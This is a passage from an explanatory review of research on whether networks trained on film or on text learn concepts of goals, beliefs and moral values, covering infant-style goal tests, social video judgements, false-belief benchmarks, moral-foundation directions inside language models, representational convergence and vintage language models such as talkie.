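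To the network, the label was an arbitrary mark that divided actors into two groups with different rules. It contained no explanation of wanting or choosing. The label unsurprisingly helped, because without it the network had to learn that there were two groups before it could learn their rules.

In another experiment, two extra pictures at the start showed whether the actor had moved by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from these pictures, which took only 320 examples. It then learned to predict where the actors would go, and was nearly perfect. A network that trained on everything at once got about 60% right with 640 examples and 85% with the largest training set. But Treger and Ullman chose self-propulsion as the first thing to learn and provided the correct classifications. Infants and chicks, which attend to things that move by themselves,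 may have evolved a similar priority.

Both networks also started from models already trained on text and captioned images. Treger and Ullman checked whether this mattered by replacing the words with meaningless codes, and got similar results.

The mover detector is like an inherited bias, because its designers built it once and it then found its own examples in the film. The animate label is closer to testimony, because someone who already knew the difference had to classify the actors. The two studies suggest that either source could give a learner a useful start, but neither can show what would happen at a much larger scale. A scene of three icons offers few clues that a girl differs from a suitcase. With a million hours of film, which would show faces, limbs, speech and people's reactions to one another, a large network might discover the distinction by itself because drawing it improves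 so many predictions.

Treger and Ullman also gave a version of the task to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, which learn from text and images together. In the animate version, an actor such as a girl walked to one of two objects, and viewers chose between two pictures of what she would do after the objects swapped places. In the inanimate version, a pendulum pushed a ball towards one of the objects.

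Treger and Ullman counted 75% of adults' answers as correct for animate actors and 81% for inanimate ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus did about as well, with 85% and 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% and 94%, so it mostly predicted that both girls and balls would repeat their movements. GPT-5.2 scored 84% and 58%. All three models were trained on plenty of testimony about what people want, and newer models have since replaced them. The task is also a little unfair, because a girl who has walked to a cake once may want the cake or may want to be on that side of the room. A quarter of the adults chose the side.

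### People's judgements of social film

Clips of real people can be used to test what a large video network has learned from natural film. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used 250 three-second clips of two people doing everyday things together. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked them to choose the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. The participants made 49,484 judgements.

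Garcia and Isik compared these judgements with the networks by representational similarity, which checks whether the same pairs of items are similar in two systems. For people, two clips are similar if viewers often pick the third clip as the odd one out. For a network, each clip produces a list of numbers, and two clips are similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. They ranked pairs of clips by similarity for people and for the network, then calculated the squared correlation between the rankings, *R*². The method requires no words from the network, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which features of a scene matter.

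The researchers kept 50 clips for the final test. Because people disagree and the judgements are sparse, even a perfect model could not reach an *R*² of 1. The researchers estimated the ceiling at 0.213 by splitting the human judgements in half and comparing the halves.

| System | *R*² with human judgements |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2, larger version | 0.086 |
| X3D-M, trained to classify actions | 0.124 |
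| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 0.127 |
| Best language model, given human captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after fine-tuning on human judgements | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2 after fine-tuning on human judgements | 0.172 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.213 |

(Garcia and Isik call the network that scored 0.086 V-JEPA 2.1 in their text and V-JEPA 2 in their full results.)

A language model that had never seen the clips thus matched people better than any of the video networks did before fine-tuning, but it worked from captions by 150 people who had watched them. The instructions asked for one sentence on the actions and interactions of the people in the clip, so each caption writer had already identified who was involved and what they were doing. Garcia and Isik contrast "friends boxing for fun" with "strangers fighting angrily", which might look alike to a network that attends to the punches. The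 language model only had to judge which sentences were similar. Its score reflects the value of testimony about a film and is little evidence of how well language models perceive.

Its lead over the video networks is also less secure than it looks from the ranking. It was the best of 22 language models, and a closely related model scored 0.086, no better than V-JEPA 2. The scores of CLIP and X3D-M are too close to 0.134 for a test on 50 clips to separate them reliably. The low score of the small V-JEPA 2.1 is harder to dismiss, because its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.080 in an analysis that resampled the pairs of clips.

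Training on human labels, even ones as crude as "dancing" or "cooking", may help a network sort social scenes as people do. Eight of the video networks had learned to classify actions using categories that people had chosen and applied, and they scored between about 0.09 and 0.12. The V-JEPA networks and VideoMAE, which learn by predicting hidden parts of a video, scored between about 0.05 and 0.09. The networks differ in many other ways, though, so the labels may not be the reason.

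### Whether fine-tuning revealed structure or taught it

Fine-tuning means giving a trained network a little further training for a particular purpose. Garcia and Isik used the judgements about the other 200 clips. When viewers had grouped clips *i* and *j* and rejected clip *k*, the network received a penalty of

max(0, *d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *k*) + 0.2),

where *d* is the distance between the network's representations of two clips. If *i* and *j* were 0.5 apart and *i* and *k* were 0.6 apart, the penalty would be 0.1. It disappears once the rejected clip is at least 0.2 further away than the other one. A second part of the training rewarded the network for matching people's similarities across larger sets of clips.

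This fine-tuning roughly doubled the score of V-JEPA 2, from 0.086 to 0.172, and nearly tripled that of V-JEPA 2.1. The gains were on clips left out of the fine-tuning, so they did not come from memorised answers. Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception is "a latent property" of video networks, which already contain most of the information and need only a small signal to make it usable.

Several results suggest that fine-tuning taught the network something more general than which clips contain particular objects, such as a drum kit. Fine-tuning adjusted less than 2% of the network's parameters and did not harm its ability to recognise actions. The benefit also carried over to the PHASE animations, where two shapes behave in a friendly, neutral or adversarial way. Garcia and Isik trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2.1's representations of 400 labelled animations and tested it on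 100 more. Fine-tuning the network raised the classifier's accuracy from 55% to 81%, although the fine-tuning data included no animations. The largest improvement was on adversarial scenes. Random guessing would score 33%, and people agree with one another about 83% of the time.

The network may nonetheless have learned a good deal from the judgements. Up to six million of its 300 million parameters, or two per cent, were adjustable, which is plenty for learning new distinctions from 24,096 judgements. Each judgement also depended on a person's understanding of the scenes. Someone who groups a hug with a pat on the shoulder has recognised both as affection, and the training passes that conclusion to the network without putting it into words. The judgements therefore serve much the same purpose as testimony, though they are not testimony in the strict sense.

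Garcia and Isik ruled out one explanation, that the network had just learned whatever captions convey. They trained another copy to reproduce the similarities between captions, and it reached only 0.123. Yet captions also explained most of the variance in human judgements that the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 explained. The shared part was 0.11 in *R*², and the part that only the video network explained was 0.04.

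Fine-tuning a network that started from random values and had never trained on film would help show whether the human judgements gave V-JEPA new information or drew on what it had already learned. If that network improved nearly as much as V-JEPA, most of the gain would have come from the judgements. If it barely improved, the gain must have depended on V-JEPA's original training. Another test would compare networks trained on film with and without people in it. Garcia and Isik report neither comparison, but V-JEPA's 55% on PHASE before fine-tuning suggests that it had already learned some of the relevant information. The results best fit an account in which film provides features such as posture, distance and gaze, and human judgements provide what Levine thinks video lacks, a way to select the features that matter.

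These results provide little evidence about concepts of harm, because the 250 clips include only two of wrestling and one of pushing, compared with 21 of crying and 18 each of laughing, drumming and brushing. A network could match these judgements very well without being able to distinguish pushing someone from rescuing them. The judges were mostly students at one American university, with an average age of 19.5, and people elsewhere may group social scenes differently.

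### Predicting how people feel about images

Value judgements are even further from what a camera records, but people's feelings about what they see can be partly predicted from the image. Colin Conwell and colleagues tested this with 180 vision networks in *The Perceptual Primacy of Feeling*. They left the networks unchanged and fitted linear formulas to predict, from the networks' internal activity, how pleasant, exciting or beautiful people found an image. The formulas accounted for most of the variation in people's average ratings that any model could have explained. Networks trained on unlabelled images also did well, so this success did not depend on training with words.

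A network can therefore represent what distinguishes a pleasant scene from an unpleasant one without having feelings or reading reviews. But the formulas came from human ratings. People had to report that snakes are unpleasant and beaches pleasant before the researchers could work out which combination of features predicted those ratings. Without the ratings, the researchers would have no reason to treat that combination as more important than the one that distinguishes indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and they couldn't tell which end of the scale was good. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner raises the same problem about which direction counts as better.

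How unpleasant a picture looks is also different from whether it shows a wrong act. Surgery looks nasty but usually helps the patient, while fraud can look like a friendly chat. Predicting average reactions to images may help a network detect some signs of harm, but the network can do this without comparing outcomes with a baseline, which a judgement of harm involves.

### Video generators and social behaviour

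Commercial video generators can produce far more elaborate social scenes than these experiments use. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 15 situations from developmental and social psychology. The prompts describe what is visible but leave out the mental states and the outcome. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table and cannot get it, while a boy watches nearby. A generator does well if its video shows the boy helping her.

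A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each video by answering five yes-or-no questions about it. Sora 2 Pro had the highest average score, 79.6%, and LTX-1.0 the lowest, 27.6%. On videos of simple helping, like the one with the pen, the best generator scored 68.9%. On empathic concern, where one character should respond to another's distress, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100%.

The averages are hard to interpret as measures of social understanding, because two of the five questions are whether the video follows the prompt and whether it looks plausible. People who rated a sample of the videos were more lenient than Gemini about appearance and stricter about whether the characters' behaviour made social sense. The benchmark includes several kinds of helping but no task about harming anyone. Peng and colleagues left the standard false-belief tasks for future models, because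 the story would not fit into a clip of five to ten seconds.

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests beliefs in short clips by stating them in the prompt. A video generator receives a picture and a sentence that describes what the character perceives, believes or wants, but no action. If the sentence says that a man thinks an object is in a particular box, the video should show him opening that box, even if it is empty. Most prompts come in pairs that use the same picture with different mental states, so a generator cannot succeed just by continuing the picture in the most usual way.

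Eleven generators produced the intended action at rates from 11.9% (LTX2.3) to 59.5% (Veo 3.1), though most of their videos looked realistic. In one common failure, which Li and colleagues call "Omniscient Bias", the character acts on the facts instead of on what he believes. The homesigners in Nicaragua likewise predicted that the newcomer with the ceramic biscuits would act on the facts. But the homesigners understood other people's desires, while Veo 3.1 did about as badly on desires (61.6%) as on beliefs (58.3%), so its difficulty seems to extend beyond false beliefs.

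The 11.9% score also counts as failures many videos in which the character did nothing relevant, rather than acting on the wrong belief. Those videos reveal little about what the generator can represent. The paired prompts give a stricter measure. Veo 3.1 got both members of a pair right 54.2% of the time, and LTX2.3 8.3% of the time.

High scores on either benchmark would not show that a network can learn about minds from film alone, because generators also train on captions written by people or by models trained on human writing. A caption such as "a mother comforts her crying son" identifies an agent, a purpose and a kind of help. A generator that makes a bystander comfort a crying girl may have learned this from film, captions or both. MindWorldBench's prompts add more testimony by stating what the character thinks. The benchmark therefore tests whether a generator can get from a stated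 belief to an action, but not whether it can infer a belief from an action, as an observer of silent film must.

### The missing test of goals and helping

The most direct test would show Woodward's reaching task to a large network trained on natural video without text, and compare its prediction errors for the two endings. A second test would do the same with films of helping and hindering. Nobody appears to have published either experiment, even though V-JEPA is available, its prediction error is a standard measure of surprise, and psychologists have been refining the films for decades.

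Several recent studies come close to testing whether video models represent an agent's goal. In one simulated environment in *LeWorldModel* (2026), an agent moves between rooms towards a goal. Partway through the video, the researchers changed the agent's colour or moved it instantly to a random place, and measured the network's surprise. They could also have made the agent turn and head for a different goal, but they did not report doing so. *Two Actions from One State* uses the same two changes. In a November 2026 review, Xu and Cai describe such tests as a way to distinguish physically plausible events from implausible ones.

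Garcia and Isik's work with PHASE comes closest to a test of helping and hindering. The classifier's 55% accuracy before fine-tuning is some evidence that training on film alone produces features relevant to helping and hindering. However, people labelled the 400 animations that the classifier learned from, and a classifier can do better than chance by using cues such as the distance between the shapes. Ullman's maze experiments showed how well such cues work and where they fail.

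V-JEPA's memory may be too short for eight earlier reaches, so a researcher running the missing tests would have to fit at least one reach and the swap into a very short film. Film of real hands and toys would be fairer than the cartoon shapes of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which would look unlike anything in V-JEPA's training. The test would also need a control in which a rod replaces the hand, as in Woodward's study. If the network's error rose just as much when a rod touched the new toy, it would have learned about toys and places but not about agents. Without such a control, a general tendency to predict repeated movements could hide an understanding of goals or be mistaken for one.

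Tests of helping have an additional problem, because a network cannot show a preference by reaching for a character. Its prediction error could show whether it predicts that the Climber will go up after a push from below, but that prediction might reflect physics alone. Researchers could instead show the Climber choosing between the Helper and the Hinderer afterwards, and measure which choice produces the larger prediction error. Materials for such experiments are starting to appear. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) extended the infant-style tasks to scenes with several agents, and Treger and Ullman cite it as further evidence that current networks have trouble attributing goals.

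If a network passed the test with proper controls, that would show that goal attribution does not depend on testimony. Failure would be much less informative, because it could occur just because the network did not retain which toy the hand was reaching for.

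## What models trained on text alone represent about minds and values

Language models trained only on text can be used to test whether human testimony is enough for a network to learn to attribute goals and beliefs. The opposite experiment is to train a network on silent film, and nobody has yet shown that such a network can attribute goals, let alone beliefs.

### GPT-3 and the language exposure hypothesis

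According to the language exposure hypothesis, which predates large language models, children learn to attribute beliefs partly from hearing sentences about what people think and know. The Nicaraguan homesigners' failures fit the hypothesis, but the homesigners had missed out on conversation as well as such sentences. A model trained only to predict text has been exposed to these sentences but has not practiced conversation.

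Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested the hypothesis on a version of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. In one of their stories, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is away. The last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the…" or "Sean goes to get the book from the…". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places:

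log *P*(box) − log *P*(basket).

A positive number means the model favours the box, which is right only if Sean missed the move. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied the places mentioned first and last, so a model could not pass by always naming the last one mentioned.

GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The human figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, most of them because they failed a check on whether they had followed the story. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The 82.7% figure is probably the better estimate for attentive adults. People's answers also depended more strongly on what Sean had seen than GPT-3's probabilities could account for. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but that something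 else must contribute.

The second half of that conclusion was premature, because one model's shortfall shows only what that model did not learn. The first half also needs qualifying, because OpenAI had given this version of GPT-3 extra training in following instructions, and a version without it got only 60.4% right. Both versions were trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. A model's success shows that the information is in the language, but a child may hear too little language to extract it in the same way.

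Four years later, the follow-up *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on the same stories. Anyone can download these models, and most are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Only 14 reliably changed their predictions according to what the character had seen. The best scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

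The follow-up also found a bias in people that language could explain. Both people and models were more inclined to expect a mistaken belief after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get", and the bias was no larger in people than in many of the models. It may arise because writers have little reason to mention what someone thinks when that person is right.

### Newer models on broader tests

Newer models do much better on a wider range of questions. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 46 kinds of psychological task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and perception. They tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025. Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 scored around 50%, while the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80%. Qwen3-235B, which takes only text as input, did about as well as GPT-5.1, so a high score does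 not seem to require training on images.

Models' scores depended heavily on the kind of question. Most scores were between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and figurative language. On questions about what someone else can perceive, the median was about 20%, although the human annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 got 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about whether someone knows about something they have or haven't seen, although children master the second task earlier.

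Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a median of 20% suggests that something was drawing the models to a wrong answer. At least one of the perspective-taking tasks was also narrow, because the researchers made it by putting new nouns into five original scenes. The instructions required an immediate answer with no written working, which makes spatial puzzles harder. Even so, we would expect this pattern from a learner that depends on testimony, because people write at length about jealousy and regret but rarely explain that someone behind a wall can't see the table.

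This weakness may be related to an older one. Tomer Ullman in 2023, and Natalie Shapira and colleagues in 2024, reported that models that passed familiar false-belief tasks failed when the tasks were slightly altered. For example, if Sean's box were made of glass, he could see that the book had gone, though the wording of the story would barely change. Tong and colleagues cite these failures as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning about minds. Those models are long out of date, and CogToM was not designed to repeat the alterations, so it doesn't show whether newer models still make these mistakes.

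Some philosophers would reject a language model's score on false-belief tests, however robust, because they think a system with no body or social life cannot attribute beliefs. This dispute matters less than it seems for the question of where the concept of belief can come from. If a model correctly predicts what mistaken people will do across many unfamiliar stories, then text contains enough information to make those predictions, whatever we call the process inside the model.

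### Ratings of words

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared human and model ratings of 4,442 words to find out which aspects of meaning a model can get from language. The ratings covered 18 dimensions, such as how good or bad the thing is (its valence), how exciting it is, and how much people experience it through sight, smell or leg movements. The models included GPT-3.5, which was trained on text alone, and GPT-4, which was trained on text and images.

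The figures below are rank correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean that the model ordered the words exactly as people did.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median, emotional and other non-sensory dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median, sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

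The most relevant result is that a model trained only on text ranked thousands of words by valence, from bad to good, in nearly the same order as people did. But with vision networks, researchers needed human ratings to tell which end of a scale was pleasant. Text already contains this information because people often write that things are dreadful or delightful.

GPT-4 improved most on the dimensions closest to sight, which suggests that training on images helped. But OpenAI disclosed little about how the two models differed, and GPT-4 also improved on dimensions such as leg movement. Some of the gap between sensory and non-sensory dimensions could also come from differences between surveys, because all the non-sensory ratings came from one earlier survey and all the sensory and motor ratings from another. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each model with individual people.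 The models agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with each other on valence, but not on most kinds of movement.

GPT-4 also matched individual people in linking words to interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body, including hunger and pain. So a model without a body can learn which words people connect with bodily feelings. That knowledge is useful for recognising harm from a description.

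### What comes to mind about abstract concepts

A model that gives the right rating when asked may not draw on that knowledge unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on a task that psychologists had used with people, which was to list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

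In the first experiment, models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers measured the correlation between models and people in which words it came up for, then averaged the four correlations. The best model's average was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Leading models of early 2026 were no closer to people than smaller ones, with GPT-5.4 at 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.26.

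When listing properties, the models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second task, the models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to things like emotion, morality or colour. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating words and 32% when listing properties.

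Chlapanis and colleagues say that models "ground" abstract concepts differently from people, tying them to different kinds of experience. The ratings suggest a narrower interpretation, that the models have much of the relevant information but do not bring it up. An assistant may have learned in post-training to answer such questions with dictionary-style definitions. Models without post-training were somewhat closer to people but showed the same general pattern, so post-training is not the whole cause. In practice, a model might correctly rate eviction as distressing when asked, yet draft a plan that involves evicting someone without considering the distress.

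### Moral foundations inside language models

A questionnaire records a model's answers but not how the model produces them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 models for the five concerns of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models formed seven pairs, each consisting of the same model before and after post-training.

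The researchers started with about 200 short scenarios for each concern. Another 200 or so described breaches of social convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. As a model processes a scenario, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, ***h***. To find a direction for care, the researchers averaged these lists over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over a comparison set:

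***v*** = mean(***h*** for care) − mean(***h*** for comparison).

They then scaled ***v*** to length 1. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for care and (1, 1) for breaches of convention. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A new text with the list (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 for care, because only the first number counts.

To check that the directions worked beyond their own scenarios, Yu and colleagues applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions picked out the right posts better than chance in all seven models without post-training. The structure therefore comes from predicting text, and post-training strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others. However, the separation was sometimes slight. A labelled post outscored a comparison post at least 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, even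 though the researchers had chosen the layer that worked best in each case.

They also intervened on the models, adding a multiple of the direction while the model was answering a questionnaire about what matters morally:

***h***′ = ***h*** + α***v***.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a positive α raised the score for that concern and a negative α lowered it, nearly in proportion to α. The effects also appeared in answers to a questionnaire on general values and a question about political views, in ways that match research on people. For instance, emphasising loyalty, authority and sanctity was associated with more conservative answers.

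These interventions show that the models use the directions, and they are some evidence against simple word association. The care direction also works on posts written in a very different style from the scenarios, and the comparison with breaches of convention makes it less likely that this direction just detects bad behaviour in general. But a direction that only tracks whether a text is about suffering might do all this too. Strengthening it could make a model agree with statements about compassion because they are on the same subject. People also write about the link between authority and conservatism, so models could have learned that link from those texts.

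A harder test would compare stories that use similar words but differ morally, such as a surgeon and an attacker each cutting someone open with a knife. If the care direction distinguished between such stories, it would be tracking harm and not just the vocabulary of harm.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the five separate directions support the view that morality has several foundations, against theories that reduce it to harm. This does not follow, because the method produces a direction for any set of labelled texts, and the researchers had already sorted theirs into five groups. The study does establish that text alone can give a model an internal variable that affects which moral claims it endorses. That goes beyond recognising harm, and no network trained on film has shown anything similar. The finding does not show that the endorsements are correct, and a model trained on different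 text might endorse different claims.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A network trained on film might still arrive at the same concepts as one trained on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Photographs and sentences can record the same events, so a network that models either well enough should end up modelling the events. Larger networks that handle more tasks should also become more alike, because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.

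The two kinds of network take different inputs, so researchers compare them using pairs of images and captions. For each pair *i*, they find the *k* images that the vision model represents as most similar to the image, and the *k* captions that the language model represents as most similar to the caption. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

score = average over *i* of |*N*_vision(*i*) ∩ *N*_text(*i*)| / *k*.

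If *k* is 10 and the two models agree on two of the ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that better language models overlapped more with vision models. The scores were only around 0.16, and the researchers left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, extended the comparison to video with 121 vision and language models. They used ten-second clips, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best score was about 0.2. With more frames and all ten captions, it approached 0.4, although the models themselves had not changed. For VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without text, the scores fitted the formula

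score = 0.41 − 0.15*f*^(−0.75) − 0.13*c*^(−1.30),

where *f* is the number of frames and *c* the number of captions. This gives 0.26 for 16 frames and one caption, and 0.40 for 80 frames and ten captions. Some of the earlier disagreement was evidently due to captions that left things out.

The language models' representations captured the order of events poorly. For a caption like "A red circle appears after a blue circle", the nearest neighbour was usually the same sentence with the colours swapped, which reverses the order. Zhu and colleagues used the models' shallower layers and averaged over all the words, so the models may have represented the order elsewhere. But a comparison that treats these sentences as nearly identical could hardly distinguish a boy who shoves a girl from a girl who shoves a boy.

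### The test with 15 million images

How often the two models pick the same neighbours depends heavily on how many pictures they can choose from. Among 1,024 pictures there may be only a few cars, so both models will pick them as neighbours of another car even if they represent cars differently. With millions of pictures, a vision model can pick a car at the same angle, while a language model can pick one whose caption is about the same make.

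Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test at this scale in *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026). With *k* still at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the overlap between two vision models or two language models remained much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers set *k* to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models was stable. A smaller test with video and text showed the same pattern.

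They concluded that language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On a set of photographs with detailed captions, agreement between the two kinds of model stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. Their full orderings of similarities matched only 51–58% as well as those of two vision models. The trend towards convergence also levelled off. Among 55 language models, recent ones that were much better at reasoning were not correspondingly closer to vision models.

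Other researchers have tried to establish what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared real similarity scores with those from randomly matched pairs, because larger networks can score higher by chance. Convergence on overall measures of similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. In September 2026 a reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), defended a broader convergence. It compared the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, and found that vision and language models shared more of these links than expected by chance. The same was true of all 143 pairs of video and text models. Agreement on the distances between items was much weaker.

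The reply does not answer Koepke's objection, since its main test used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is a coarse comparison, so the neighbours on which models agree may just belong to the same broad category. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which ranks ways of comparing representations by how strict they are, likewise places shared neighbours among the least strict.

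### What convergence would show about minds and values

If a model trained on text and a model trained on film learned the same structure, testimony would be sufficient for learning it but not necessary. The evidence already points this way for broad categories of visible things. It is less clear that the world alone explains the match, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and both models may be picking up those choices. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that convergence could reflect shared statistical patterns without showing that the models have recovered reality.

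Goals and values are a harder case. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each kind of data corresponds one-to-one with the underlying events. Huh and colleagues themselves note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Behaviour can similarly fail to reveal wants, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite wants can produce identical behaviour. If a film of a story is compatible with two sets of wants and the novelist states which is right, even perfect models of the film and the novel need not converge.

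The experiments have barely addressed this problem. Most compare captioned scenes, and models agreeing that two pictures both show dogs is not evidence about their concepts of harm. The captions are also testimony about the scenes, like the captions that helped a language model match people's judgements of social clips. Vision and language models agree least about differences within a single visible category, and many moral distinctions are of this kind. A vision model might group a picture of the playground shove with other pictures of children playing, while a language model groups the caption with stories about bullies.

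## What happens when the training text is changed

The most direct way to test how much of a language model's moral outlook comes from its training text is to train two networks of the same design, in the same way, on different people's writing, and then ask both the same moral questions. If their answers differ by more than chance variation between training runs can explain, the difference comes from the writing.

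Agreement between the two models is harder to interpret. They may share a concept because any learner would form it, or because both sets of writers already had it. People in 1900 also wrote about pain, for example. Changing the text can show that a model inherited a particular verdict from particular people, but not that a concept is independent of testimony, because every version of the text is testimony.

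### talkie and its modern twin

A vintage language model is one trained only on text written before a chosen date. In April 2026, Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie, the largest they knew of, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

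They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. According to the release notes from talkie-lm, the project's account on a model-sharing site, the twin is meant for controlled comparisons. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

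The twins' texts differ in quality as well as age. Software had to transcribe talkie's text from printed pages, and it made many mistakes. In a controlled experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. If talkie gives an odd answer to a moral question, it may be repeating an old opinion from its text, or it may just have learned less from that text.

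Some later text also got through the filter. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the full model can give a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Some post-war moral opinion may have got in the same way. The text also covers a long period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, notes that it runs from 1831 to 1930, probably with more from the later years. talkie was only moderately good at matching the style of a given decade, so its moral answers could mix Victorian opinions with those of the 1920s.

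Post-training adds a modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, rate talkie's replies, and rewarded those it rated highly. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and report that the smaller version wrote in modern-style lists afterwards. A clean comparison would use the versions of talkie and its twin from before post-training, both of which are available.

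### Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM

Ranke-4B is a family of vintage models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that economic historians trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing the models could show when a verdict changed. If the 1913 model's answers opposed women voting and a later model's did not, the likely cause would be the text written in between. Differences between talkie and its twin are harder to interpret, because old books and newspapers differ from web pages in subject and style as well as age.

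In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a team in Zurich gives the reconstruction of past beliefs as one purpose of such models. They say this requires carefully dated text, enforced cutoffs and systematic checks for anachronism. Luo and colleagues provide one such check, which measures how surprising a model finds a description of a historical event:

surprise = −log₂ *P*(description) / length of the description in bytes.

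Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole description, so less expected events score higher. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, vintage models' scores were higher for events after their training cutoffs, while a modern model's scores changed comparatively little across the period.

Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and tried to keep modern ideas out of its post-training. Each reply in the post-training examples could use only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This excludes modern vocabulary more strictly than talkie's method does. But a Claude model wrote the first thousand questions for those replies, and people today reviewed them, so modern interests could still have influenced what TypewriterLM learned to discuss.

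### Twelve moral questions for talkie and GPT-5.5

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The study tested whether conversing with a model of the past would weaken people's belief that morals have declined, and it did. The researchers turned 12 survey questions about morals into unfinished sentences so that people could try to predict a model's answers.

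The sentences concerned married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and openly homosexual teachers. The researchers sampled each model 25 times per sentence and generally used its most common verdict. The verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5 were opposite on 10 of the 12 sentences.

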